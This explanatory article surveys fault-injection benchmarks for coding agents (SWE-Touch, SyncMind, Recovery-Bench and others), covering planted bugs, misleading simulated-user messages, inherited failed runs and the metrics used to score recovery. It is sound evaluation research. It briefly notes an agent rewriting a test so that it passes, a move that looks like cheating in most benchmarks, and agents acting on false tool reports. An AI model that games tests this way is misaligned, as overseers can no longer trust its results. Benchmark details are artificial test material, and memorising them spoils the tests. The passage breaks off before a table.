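# How often coding agents recover from injected bugs and corrupted repositories

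## What a fault-injection test of a coding agent measures

In a fault-injection test, researchers damage a system on purpose and observe how it responds. Since 2025 several groups have applied the method to coding agents. They plant a bug in the code that an agent is repairing, take away its permission to write files, or start it from another agent's wrong solution. Then they compare the agent's success with that of undisturbed runs on the same tasks.

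A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it declares a task finished. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into commands, returns their output and sets limits. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran nine models in a harness that offers little more than a command line, with a limit of 100 steps. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave their agents separate tools for running commands, editing files and declaring the task complete, and stopped them after 80 steps. A run is one attempt at a task, including every action and result. The same agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, which makes almost every number below harder to interpret.

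### The tasks

Most of the tasks take the form that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in *SWE-bench* (2023). They gathered about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that had resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's whole codebase as it stood before the human fix, but not the tests used to score its work. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, and the agent's code must make them pass too. The others, a median of 51 per task, check that existing behaviour still works. If any of these tests fails, the task counts as unresolved.

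The best model of 2023 resolved 1.96% of these tasks. By August 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.2% of a 200-task sample that Tan and colleagues drew from SWE-bench Verified, with no faults injected. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), a paper on a software-repair agent, describes SWE-bench Verified as a human-curated subset of 500 tasks with cleaner problem statements and reliable tests. A success rate that high makes it possible to measure how much an injected fault lowers it.

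Three other benchmarks offer harder or broader tasks. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks in which the agent uses the command line to work on a whole machine, including its files, installed software and configuration. *SWE-Bench Pro* contains 1,865 longer problems from 41 repositories. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 original tasks in 91 repositories and five programming languages. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's hand-written checks test what the code does, not how the agent wrote it.

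Hidden tests don't always show whether an agent has fixed a bug. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected defects in the tasks. Their review led to the quarantine of 73 tasks, 32 of them because the tests were insufficient. An agent could leave a planted bug in place and still pass tests like these.

### Where fault injection comes from

Programmers in the 1970s seeded programs with known bugs and used the share that testers missed to estimate how many real bugs remained. Engineers who study the dependability of whole computer systems injected faults instead because natural failures are hard to trace and harder to reproduce. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) explained that a crash destroys evidence and that an error may surface long after its cause. The paper proposed creating faults deliberately and monitoring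 their effects, which requires knowing the system's built-in mechanisms for detection and recovery.

Recovery happens during a run, and the final status can hide it or even give the opposite impression. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes killing an automated workflow just after it had asked a code-hosting service to merge a change but before it had recorded the merge. A simple version of the workflow restarted, requested the merge again and reported success. A guarded version requested the merge only once, referred the uncertain outcome to a human and marked itself as failed. Scoring by final status would have ranked the simple version higher, even though it was wrong to repeat the request.

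Hidden tests are much better evidence than a workflow's own report, but they also don't show whether the agent recovered from the planted bug. The agent may pass because it found and fixed the bug, because it rewrote the file for other reasons, or because the bug never reached the code. If it fails, it might have failed the task even without the bug.

### Four events in a faulted run

To tell these cases apart, a test must separately record whether the fault took effect and whether the agent encountered it, noticed it, and repaired it.

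An injected fault does not always take effect. In 6.4% of the faulted runs that Tan and colleagues scored, none of the scheduled edits changed the repository, but they kept those runs in their averages. Keeping them is defensible, because dropping runs after the fact can bias a comparison, but it slightly dilutes the measured effect. Jarmak is stricter about crash tests and treats a trial as invalid, not as a recovery, if the kill missed the intended moment. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, a study of interrupted tool calls, Xu (2026) also records whether a fault was present separately from the outcome.

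Whether an agent encounters an injected fault depends partly on which files it opens and which commands it runs. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, though with customer-service agents and not coding agents. In one test, an airline's booking tool reports that it has changed a reservation when it has changed nothing, and the agent can discover the error only by looking up the reservation again. One model had the contradicting record in view before it first used the false report in all 29 of its runs, while another never had it in view in 30 runs. Across five models, 101 of 141 runs treated the false report as true, but the contradicting record had appeared first in only 17 of those 101. The total of 101 therefore shows that the error spread, but is very little evidence of whether agents disregard information in front of them.

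The first symptom of a fault is also not enough to diagnose it. When a software package is missing, Chen and colleagues count the import error as first contact with the fault, but they credit the agent with sufficient evidence only after an attempt to install or download the package has also failed. Without that distinction, an agent that gives up at the first error looks the same as one that keeps trying to get an unavailable package until its budget runs out, because both fail the task.

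To count an agent as having noticed a fault, researchers need to see it either name the fault or change the faulty code because of the fault. If the agent replaces a damaged function without comment, it is unclear whether it noticed the fault, so researchers have to read the record of the run and make a judgement.

Repair is a further step, and agents often fail at it. In a sample of runs that Tan and colleagues examined closely, 28% of those in which the agent acted against the planted edit still ended unresolved. In the airline test, He and colleagues found a related problem. In 27 runs, an agent relied on the false report before seeing the record that contradicted it. By the end of 26 of those runs, the agent no longer endorsed the report, but it had already acted on it, and changing its mind did not undo that action.

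### Resolve rate, drop and retention

Suppose an agent attempts each of *N* tasks once in a clean run, without the fault, and once in a faulted run. Let *c*ᵢ be 1 if the clean run solves task *i* and 0 if it does not, and let *f*ᵢ be the same for the faulted run. The resolve rate is the share of tasks solved:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i \qquad\qquad F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i f_i$$

The drop, in percentage points, is the difference between the two rates. Retention is the share of tasks solved in clean runs that the agent also solves in faulted runs:

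$$\text{drop} = 100\,(C - F) \qquad\qquad \text{retention} = \frac{\sum_i c_i f_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

The drop subtracts the tasks that only the faulted run solved from those that only the clean run solved. Retention counts only the tasks solved in both runs. Neither number means much when clean success is close to zero. MiniMax M2.5 solved none of the 25 DeepSWE tasks that Tan and colleagues gave it, with or without planted edits, so its drop of zero is not evidence of robustness.

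The details of these measures differ between papers. For retention, Tan and colleagues count a task as solved when the agent solves it in a majority of three runs. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs two continuations of the same half-finished run, one with a change and one without. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which agents inherit wrong solutions, averages results over the different inherited solutions for each task, then over tasks. A retention of 90% in one paper and 30% in another may reflect these choices as well as differences between the agents.

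### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent attempts 100 tasks, once clean and once faulted.

| | Faulted run solves it | Faulted run fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run solves it | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Clean run fails | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

The drop is 80 − 74 = 6 points, and retention is 70/80 = 87.5%. The agent lost ten tasks and gained four. Such gains also occur in real data. When Tan and colleagues compared majority outcomes, only about three tasks went from solved to unsolved for every one that went the other way. The drop alone does not determine retention, which could be anywhere from 67.5% to 92.5% with the same totals of 80 and 74, depending on how much the two sets of solved tasks overlap.

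Rerunning the agent without a fault helps estimate how much of the loss the fault caused. Suppose this rerun solves 76 of the original 80 tasks. Retention between the two clean runs is then 95%, so chance alone would account for about four of the ten losses and the fault for roughly the other six, or 7.5 points of retention. Chance affects retention especially strongly because retention counts only tasks that the first run solved, some of them by luck, so a rerun can lose tasks but not gain any. It affects the drop less, since lucky successes among the other 20 tasks offset the losses.

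A single pair of runs on 100 tasks cannot establish a 6-point drop, which is why repeated runs matter so much in this literature. The two runs disagree on 14 tasks, of which 10 were solved only without the fault and 4 only with it. If the fault made no difference, each of the 14 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur about 18% of the time.

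Suppose someone reads the records of the 100 faulted runs and finds that the agent noticed the fault in 70 of them and succeeded in 58 of those. In the other 30, it showed no sign of noticing the fault, and it succeeded in 16.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Faulted runs in which the agent notices | 70/100 | 70% |
| Faulted runs in which it notices and succeeds | 58/100 | 58% |
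| Success among runs that notice | 58/70 | 82.9% |
| Success among runs that do not notice | 16/30 | 53.3% |
| Success among all faulted runs | 74/100 | 74% |
| Retention | 70/80 | 87.5% |

An author could correctly calculate 58%, 74%, 82.9% or 87.5% and report it as "the recovery rate". The 58% figure excludes the 16 successes in which the agent never showed that it had noticed a fault. The 74% figure includes them, although some may not involve any recovery. The 82.9% figure measures how often the agent repaired the faults it noticed, so an agent that noticed only the easiest faults could score very well. If the agent never opened the damaged file in 10 of the 30 silent runs, another possible rate is 77.8%, because it noticed the fault in 70 of the 90 runs where it had the chance.

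The gap between 82.9% and 53.3% may be partly due to the benefit of noticing the injected fault. But an agent probably notices more faults on tasks it understands well, and it would have solved more of those tasks anyway.

### How the experiments differ

The main experiments of 2026 differ in what the researchers damage, when they damage it, what they tell the agent, and what they count as success.

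| Experiment | Damage | Timing | What the agent learns | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Touch (Tan and colleagues) | A small edit that conflicts with the task | During the run, up to three times by default | A message presents the edit as the user's; some runs omit it | All hidden tests pass |
| SWE-Shift (Huang and colleagues) | Code, tools, running processes, goals or evidence | At one of nine points in the run | A message, a changed tool response, or only the altered workspace | Current requirements met and still-valid work preserved |
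| ImpasseBench (Chen and colleagues) | File permissions, dependencies, tests or the machine itself | From the start or at a set point, depending on the fault | Only the error messages it runs into | The right response to that particular fault |
| SWE-Residual (Li and colleagues) | The whole starting state, left by an agent that wrongly submitted its work as complete | Before the run | Nothing beyond the original request | All hidden tests pass |

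Injected damage has to affect the outcome but leave the task solvable. Tan and colleagues run tests to confirm that the edit alone does not solve the task, that the reference fix alone does, and that the two together fail. An agent that writes the reference fix but leaves the edit in place will fail. Huang and colleagues require that ignoring the change can make an otherwise successful run fail, and that there is still at least one valid way to complete the task. For some of their faults, Chen and colleagues deliberately leave no valid way to complete the task, to test whether agents stop. These checks cannot establish whether injected damage resembles the mistakes agents make on their own.

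The timing of a fault affects how likely the agent is to encounter it. In their main experiment, Tan and colleagues apply the edit when the agent reads or modifies the affected code, so the agent is already looking at the right place. On longer tasks, where that trigger might seldom fire, they insert edits at fixed fractions of the run's expected length. Damage in the middle of a run may also contradict something the agent read earlier, whereas an agent that starts from a damaged repository has not read an earlier version to compare it with.

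A score's meaning depends most on how the test defines success. ImpasseBench requires the agent to retry and carry on when a temporary error clears on a second try. If the agent can edit the code but cannot read the tests, it should save its patch and report it as unverified. If the file system is read-only, it should ask for outside help. The hidden tests will fail in that case however well the agent behaves, so a resolve rate would record the run as a failure.

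## The first benchmarks, 2025: outdated functions and machines left by failed runs

Two benchmarks from 2025 tested recovery before the experiments in the table above. SyncMind, published in February, leaves one function in a repository at an older version. Recovery-Bench, published in August, starts agents on machines where a weaker agent has already tried a task and failed.

Far stronger models have since replaced the ones tested in both. In the August results, Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest score on undamaged Terminal-Bench tasks, at 34.8%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 87.4% on a revised version of the benchmark, according to the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. The success rates below are therefore out of date, but the two designs have measurement problems that better models do not remove.

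### SyncMind: a function that missed an update

*SyncMind* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a common problem in shared codebases. While one developer works on a task, another changes the code, and the first carries on with an outdated picture of it. The paper describes this by distinguishing the real state of the repository at each moment, *S*, from the agent's belief about it, *B*.

1. At time *T*₀ the agent starts its task, and its belief matches the repository.
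2. At *T*₁ a colleague makes an update. The repository changes, but the agent's belief does not.
3. At *T*₂ the agent finishes work that rests on the old belief. Now *B*₂ ≠ *S*₂, and the work may fail.
4. To recover, the agent has to find out what the update was and revise its belief until *B*ₙ = *S*ₙ at some later time *T*ₙ.

Because nobody can read a belief directly off a language model, Guo and colleagues represent an outdated belief with old code in the repository. The agent has not worked on the project before, so it has no earlier understanding to correct. It opens a repository in which one function is older than the code around it, which resembles a botched merge more than a colleague's update that the agent hasn't seen.

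SyncBench packages 21 popular Python projects from GitHub with everything needed to run their tests. Each candidate task replaces one function with the most recent earlier version that makes the tests fail. The replaced function is one that the test imports in Callee tasks, and the test function itself in Caller tasks. This produced 24,332 candidates. Filtering left 8,461, in which the current repository passes more than one test and the altered one fails at least one. Because a run cost $0.56 on average, the researchers evaluated models on a sample of 300 tasks, half of each kind.

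One Callee task comes from Requests, a library for fetching web pages. A function that prepares connections takes four arguments in the current version but only two in the old one. Other code in the library still passes the newer arguments, so Python raises a type error, and 131 of the 329 tests fail. An agent could silence the error by making the old function accept the extra arguments and ignore them, but the current version uses them to handle client certificates and security settings.

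In a Caller task, the correct repair may be to change the test, which would look like cheating in most benchmarks. In one successful run, an agent found that a test relied on a package that was not installed and started rewriting the test to work without it.

In SyncBench, the first message the agent receives contains the output of the failing tests and tells it to fix that error, so the benchmark does not measure whether agents notice a fault. Guo and colleagues also describe cases in which an old function changes the test output while every test still passes. Those cases would be a better test of noticing, but the evaluated version leaves them out. SyncBench also has no clean run for comparison, because without the old function there is nothing to repair. Its recovery rate is therefore an ordinary success rate, and drop and retention cannot be calculated.

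### Working alone and asking for help

Each agent has 30 turns and an imaginary budget of $1,000. Exploring the repository is free, while submitting a fix costs $100. If the fix fails, the agent can try again until it runs out of turns or money. The instructions advise against running the full test suite because unrelated files may be under revision and fail for other reasons.

In what the paper calls independent recovery, the agent can only explore and submit. In collaborative recovery, it can also spend $100 to ask a colleague a question. A second language model plays the colleague and has the history of the update and the correct solution.

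Guo and colleagues report five kinds of measure:

- Success requires the test command to finish without an error and every test result to match that of the current repository.
- Localisation accuracy is the share of tasks in which the agent identifies the right file or, more strictly, the right function.
- Conditional success is the success rate among the tasks in which the agent found the right place.
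- The assistance-seeking rate is the share of turns that the agent spends on questions.
- Efficiency is the share of the available turns and money that it uses.

| Model | Finds the function, alone | Repairs it, alone | Repairs it, with a collaborator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.67% | 0.33% | 1.33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.00% | 2.67% | 3.33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.97% | 3.99% | 5.32% |
| GPT-4o | 9.33% | 4.00% | 8.00% |
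| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 35.00% | 7.33% | 7.67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.33% | 16.33% | 19.00% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.35% | 28.18% | 33.70% |

The percentages for Claude 3.5 Sonnet do not correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 300, but they do out of 181, so it may not have attempted the same set as the other models. Its lead is large enough that this probably does not change the models' ranking.

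The models failed in different ways. DeepSeek-V2.5 often found the outdated function but seldom repaired it. GPT-4o mini rarely submitted a fix. Working alone, it used 1.3% of its turns to submit fixes, or about 0.4 submissions per task, so at least six in ten tasks ended without one. Llama 3.1 8B submitted about nine times per task, almost using up its budget, but repaired almost nothing.

The turn limit also affected the results. When Guo and colleagues allowed 50 turns instead of 30, the success rate of Llama 3.1 70B working alone rose from 2.67% to 7.33%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 0.33% to 0.67%. Some of the failures in the table therefore happened because agents ran out of turns, not because they were unable to recover.

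Conditional success is the least reliable of these measures. Llama 3.1 70B located the function in only 15 tasks, which may have been the easiest, and repaired it in 8, for a conditional rate of 53%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet located the function in more than half of its tasks, but its rate was 50%. The published rates also equal overall success divided by localisation accuracy, which is correct only if the agent located the function in every task it repaired.

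Every model did better with a collaborator, by between 0.34 and 5.52 percentage points. One point is three tasks out of 300, so chance could easily account for the smaller gains. Agents seldom asked for help. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which asked most often, used only 4.86% of its turns to ask questions, a little over one question per task.

The questions mainly helped agents find the fault. With a collaborator, GPT-4o located the right function in 34.67% of tasks, up from 9.33%, but its success rate rose only from 4% to 8%. In one recorded exchange, an agent asked which function was out of date and where it was, and the collaborator answered both questions. Localisation accuracy in the collaborative runs therefore partly measures whether the agent asked.

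The agents rarely asked questions, which Guo and colleagues interpret as unwillingness to collaborate. The price of asking does not seem to be the reason. Halving or doubling it changed the assistance-seeking rate by less than half a percentage point, though they tested this only on the two Llama 3.1 models.

They also estimated the most that help could achieve. GPT-4o, given the correct solution, wrote complete instructions for each repair, and GPT-4o mini had one turn to carry them out. It succeeded in 86.33% of tasks, compared with 5.32% when it had to decide for itself what to ask. Since the instructions more or less contained the answer, this shows that GPT-4o mini could apply most of the repairs when told how. The result is weaker evidence that asking more questions would have closed the gap.

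### Recovery-Bench: another agent's leftovers

In Recovery-Bench, a failed run causes the damage, so it can be anywhere on the machine, whereas SyncBench damages one function in a known place. Letta, a company that builds long-running agents, had the small model gpt-4o-mini attempt Terminal-Bench tasks from a clean start and kept only the runs that failed (*Introducing Recovery-Bench*, 2025). It then started other agents from what those runs left, including edited files, misapplied patches and the command record.

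Letta tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. Their average success rate was 26.3% on the original Terminal-Bench and 11.2% on Recovery-Bench, a drop of 15.1 percentage points, or 57% in relative terms.

The ranking also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet came first on the clean tasks, with 34.8%, but third on Recovery-Bench, where GPT-5 came first after scoring 20.2% on the clean tasks. The workshop paper *Recovery-Bench*, by Shangyin Tan, Kevin Lin and colleagues, concludes that an agent's ability to work despite a failed run's leftovers is a distinct measure of performance.

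If both averages cover the same five models, GPT-5 lost at most 9 points and Claude 4 Sonnet lost at least 16. GPT-5 came first, so it scored at least the average of 11.2%. Claude 4 Sonnet came third, so it scored at most a third of the five models' combined 56 points, or 18.7%.

That difference is substantial, but part of it may come from GPT-5's low score on the clean tasks, which left less room for a drop. If GPT-5 did badly on those tasks for some reason specific to that setup, its rise in the ranking would overstate its ability to recover. Sampling error is also considerable at this scale. On a benchmark of 89 tasks, the size of the later Terminal-Bench 2.0, a 20% success rate from one attempt per task has a standard error of about four percentage points.

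### What two separate averages leave open

The fall from 26.3% to 11.2% may overstate the harm done by what failed runs left behind, because the two averages may cover different tasks. Letta describes 26.3% as the score in the original Terminal-Bench setting, but Recovery-Bench contains only tasks that gpt-4o-mini failed, which are probably harder than average.

Suppose, as an invented example, that gpt-4o-mini solves 10% of the original tasks and the five stronger models solve all of those too. The stronger models' clean success rate on the remaining 90% would then be (26.3 − 10)/90, or 18.1%. Their success rate on those tasks would fall from 18.1% to 11.2%, a drop of about 7 points instead of 15.

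Task selection could also change the ranking, even if the damaged machines had no effect. A model that leads on clean machines because it does well on easy tasks would lose that advantage once those tasks were removed.

Even if the tasks were identical, two averages would not show what happened on each task. A single agent with these two scores could have a retention anywhere from zero to 43%. It is quite plausible that the agent would do better on some tasks, because a failed run may leave useful work behind, such as an installed package or a nearly finished program.

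*UndoBench* (2026) counts recovery from a fault only for agents that can complete the same workflow when no fault occurs. Its 36 workflows simulate business systems, not coding repositories.

Some of the inherited machines might also be beyond repair. If gpt-4o-mini deleted a file that the task requires and no copy exists, any later agent will fail. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark built from errors that tool-using agents made themselves, restores the same saved state for every agent and sorts the errors into three groups: those for which a repair has worked, those that provably cannot be repaired under stated assumptions, and those whose status is unknown.

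### Environment, summary or full history

Letta also varied how much the new agent learned about the failed run:

| Condition | State of the machine | Information about the failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Environment only | As the failed run left it | None |
| Environment and summary | As the failed run left it | A summary of the earlier actions |
| Environment and full history | As the failed run left it | All the earlier actions |

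Performance was already well below the clean level when the agent received only the machine. It was lower with the summary and lowest with the full history. Letta attributes these further drops to "context pollution", meaning that mistaken actions and reasoning in the text the model reads distract or mislead it.

These comparisons are more convincing than the one with the clean average because all three conditions start from failed runs, so the greater difficulty of the selected tasks does not explain why agents did worse with more information. The comparisons still do not show why the history did harm. Its commands might have led the new agent to the same wrong approach, or its length alone might have hurt. Comparing it with an equally long but harmless history would help to separate these explanations.

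There is also no condition that pairs a clean machine with the failed history, so there is no way to tell whether the history misleads agents in general or mainly when the machine is also damaged. The history also came from a much weaker model. A strong agent's own failed attempts might contain fewer basic errors, or they might be more persuasive because they resemble its current reasoning.

Letta has a commercial interest in the result because its software manages what an agent keeps in its context. This makes independent tests more valuable, though it is no reason to reject the finding. In 2026, SWE-Shift examined the effect of removing earlier dialogue, and SWE-Residual gave agents wrong patches that another agent had submitted as finished.

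### Later uses of failed runs

One later study reused Recovery-Bench with stronger models, but its results give little evidence about whether they recover better. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol) on 12 of the benchmark's failed states. Each run used one of three instructions: to retry, to verify the existing result, or to replace the previous agent. Eight runs of every combination of state, model and instruction made 864 in total, of which 47 (5.4%) succeeded.

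That figure is not comparable with Letta's 11.2%. In 487 of the runs the model failed to follow the test's protocol, and only one of those received any credit. Another 13 were invalid for technical reasons. Of the 364 runs that reached the normal scoring step, 46 (12.6%) succeeded. The closeness of this rate to the 2025 average means little, because the sample has only 12 starting states and discarding the runs that broke protocol may have removed some kinds of task more often than others.

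Xu and colleagues mainly studied a different problem: repeated tests can agree on the best strategy even when almost every run fails. Some evaluations check for this agreement. For Luna, comparisons based on one run per strategy agreed 85.4% of the time, but the chosen strategies succeeded in only 1.4% of later runs. All the agreement came from cases in which every strategy failed and tied at zero. Rankings of agents should therefore be reported with their success rates.

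*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) turned failed runs into training material. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, first attempted terminal tasks. The researchers saved the state of the machine before the scoring tests could alter it, and kept the states from failed attempts. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then continued from those states. It had access to the full history of the failed run and to the fact that the run had failed, but not to the hidden tests' output. About 10,000 successful continuations remained after filtering, and the researchers trained the small model on 6,000 of them.

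In a second stage, the researchers restored a failed state from one of the small model's own runs, had the model make 16 separate attempts to recover from it, and reinforced the attempts that did better than the rest of the group. They mixed these recovery attempts with ordinary attempts from a clean start.

The trained model solved 34.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks from a clean start, up from 20.2%, and 58.4% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 45.2%. Some of this improvement may come from imitating a stronger model rather than from practice in recovery. However, Xie and colleagues' model recovered more often than one trained with the standard form of the same reinforcement learning method in all five categories of error they examined.

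Xie and colleagues trained their model with the full failed history, the condition in which Letta's models had done worst. They did not train a version without the history, so it is unclear whether the model learned to use it or only to recover despite it.

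## SWE-Touch: bugs planted while the agent works

In SWE-Touch, the agent starts from the ordinary repository, and the harness plants a bug in the code while the agent is repairing it. A simulated user claims to have written the new code and asks the agent to keep it. In Recovery-Bench, by contrast, the machine is already damaged when the agent starts.

Tan and colleagues chose this setting because people and agents often change the same repository. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of real sessions with coding agents, they found changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of sessions. That figure does not measure how often users edit the lines an agent is working on, or how often such edits break anything. In most sessions the agent wrote either all of the code or none of it, so some of these changes may have involved little shared work. Tan and colleagues call their planted edits a controlled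 extreme, and the results measure performance under stress rather than in a typical session.

### Building an edit that conflicts with the fix

The researchers first had to find code that an agent would almost certainly visit. They had GPT 5.5, GLM 5.1 and MiniMax M2.7 each attempt every task without interference, and recorded which lines each model read and changed. They preferred to target lines that all the models had changed, which they could do in 174 of the 200 tasks. Where there were no such lines, they used lines that all the models had read (24 tasks) or, as a last resort, lines from the human fix (2 tasks).

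A separate agent running GPT 5.5 then wrote the edit. It received the issue, the target code, the tests and the human fix, with instructions to imitate a confident developer who has misunderstood the problem. The edit might handle too few cases, for example, or discard information that the correct fix needs. The instructions ruled out syntax errors, obvious sabotage and changes to tests. The edits change 7.0 lines on average, compared with 13.3 for the human fixes.

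Each edit then had to meet three conditions. Let *R* be the original repository, *e* the edit and *f* the human fix. Let *V* be 1 if the code passes all the tests that the fix should turn from failing to passing, and 0 otherwise:

$$V(R+e)=0 \qquad\qquad V(R+f)=1 \qquad\qquad V(R+e+f)=0$$

The edit alone must fail, so an agent cannot solve the task by accepting it. The human fix alone must pass, and the two together must fail.

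Only 150 of the 200 tasks have an edit that met all three conditions. For another 42, the human fix no longer applied cleanly once the edit was in place, so the researchers could not test the two together. Those edits do not solve the task, but they have not been shown to conflict with a correct fix. The remaining 8 tasks have no edit, and the agent receives only messages. Tan and colleagues kept all 200 tasks in their averages. The 8 tasks without an edit slightly reduce the measured drop, and the 42 untested edits could raise or lower it.

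GPT 5.5 was one of the models tested, but it also helped choose the targets, wrote the edits and later classified the failures. It might be more likely than other models to catch mistakes like its own, or more likely to accept them. This probably didn't determine which model scored highest, because Claude Opus 4.8 had no part in building the benchmark and did about as well.

### Delivering the same edit up to three times

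When one of the agent's commands reads or changes code that overlaps the planted edit, the harness inserts the edit and delivers a message from the user. By default, it does this up to three times per run.

GPT-4o writes the messages. It is given the task, the agent's recent actions and the edit, but not the correct fix. Its instructions describe a user who is sincere, confident and wrong. In the first message, the user asks the agent in a friendly tone to continue from the edit. The next message is firmer, and in the last the user insists that the agent stop reverting or rewriting their code.

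The harness makes the change after the agent's command has run, so the agent's latest view of the code may already be out of date. When there is no message, the agent has no warning. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) gives an example. An agent reads a shop's settings and sees that orders of 100 or more qualify for free shipping. Something outside the agent's view then lowers the threshold to 50. When asked whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent says no, because the old setting is still in its conversation history. To avoid this error, an agent has to reread files even when it has no particular reason to think they have changed.

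On SWE-bench Verified, each delivery in a run uses the same edit. Its effect depends on what the agent has done since the previous one:

- If the agent left the edit alone, the harness may insert a second copy.
- If the agent restored the original code, the harness puts the edit back and so undoes the correction.
- If the agent rewrote the passage, the edit may no longer match the surrounding text, and only the message arrives.

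The harness inserted the edit three times in 4,426 of the 5,399 scored runs, or 82%. Most of the runs with fewer insertions came from Claude Opus 4.8, which typically reverted the edit and then rewrote the passage, so the harness could no longer find the text it needed to match. The model's small drop is therefore partly due to fewer insertions, although its own repairs reduced their number.

Reapplying the edit can also penalise agents for checking their work. Up to the third delivery, an agent that corrects the edit and then rereads the code can trigger another insertion, because rereading counts as reaching the code. An agent that finishes without rereading keeps its correction.

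### Results on SWE-bench Verified

The 200 tasks were drawn at random from those with complete runs by the three models that located the code. Of these tasks, 101 come from the web framework Django. Nine models attempted each task three times without planted bugs and three times with them, all in the command-line harness mini-SWE-agent.

The table's last two columns count the tasks whose majority outcome changed from solved to unsolved (lost) or from unsolved to solved (gained).

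| Model | Clean | Faulted | Drop (points) | Retention | Tasks lost | Tasks gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | 1.3 | 95.0% | 8 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | 1.8 | 96.0% | 7 | 3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | 4.3 | 83.3% | 25 | 16 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | 4.8 | 90.3% | 15 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | 6.0 | 87.2% | 18 | 9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | 9.5 | 78.3% | 33 | 10 |
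| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | 11.0 | 81.5% | 28 | 7 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | 13.8 | 78.1% | 34 | 6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | 16.5 | 60.8% | 47 | 9 |

The mean drop is 7.7 points. There is hardly any evidence that the bugs harmed GPT 5.5, which lost 8 tasks and gained 7. The difference for Claude Opus 4.8 is also small enough to be chance. At the other end of the range, Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 47 tasks and gained 9, which would almost never happen by chance.

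GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.7 Max have similar drops but different retention. GLM 5.1 lost ten more tasks than Qwen 3.7 Max but made up for most of them with gains. Some of that turnover probably comes from ordinary variation between runs, but how much is unknown because Tan and colleagues do not report retention between two sets of clean runs. Their clean and faulted runs are independent from the first step, unlike the forked runs in SWE-Shift.

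A model's success rate on clean runs only loosely predicts how far it drops on faulted ones. MiniMax M2.7 ranked third on clean runs but eighth on faulted runs. Qwen 3.7 Max scored 1.3 points below it on clean runs and 7.6 points above it on faulted runs.

Recovery can also take extra work that the resolve rate doesn't measure. Claude Opus 4.8 used 38% more tokens (the units in which models read and write text) in faulted runs than in clean ones, and its average number of model calls rose from 24.5 to 30.9. DeepSeek V4 Pro also made more calls, but its resolve rate still fell 11 points. GPT 5.5 made slightly fewer calls in faulted runs than in clean ones.

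### Longer tasks

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on 25 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 25 from DeepSWE, with two runs per condition and a limit of 500 steps. The harness inserted edits at 25%, 50% and 75% of the number of commands the same model had used in its clean run. Each edit was different, so the harness did not reinsert code that the agent had already removed.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro, clean | SWE-Bench Pro, faulted | DeepSWE, clean | DeepSWE, faulted |
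|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.0% | 68.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% |
| GPT 5.5 | 38.0% | 38.0% | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.0% | 48.0% | 18.0% | 12.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.1% | 32.8% | 19.4% | 16.8% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.0% | 26.0% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34.0% | 32.0% | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 32.6% | 24.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.6% | 24.6% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 20.0% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

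The mean drop was 4.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 3.4 on DeepSWE. The DeepSWE mean is misleadingly small because five of the nine models solved less than 5% of the tasks even without a fault, so their scores could barely fall. The other four dropped by a mean of 6.6 points.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 lost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro but lost 10 and 8 points on DeepSWE. With 50 runs per condition, those drops amount to five and four runs, too few to show that the strongest models become vulnerable on long tasks. The planted edits on DeepSWE also average only 10.8 changed lines, while the reference solutions average 730. An agent has far more code of its own to get wrong, so a few failures in either condition are weak evidence about the edit.

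### Which part of the intervention does the damage

Unlike a clean run, a faulted run contains a wrong edit, a misleading message, and repeated interruptions. To separate their effects, Tan and colleagues ran four models with only the messages, with only the silent edit, and with both at different frequencies. The table gives the change from each model's clean run in percentage points.

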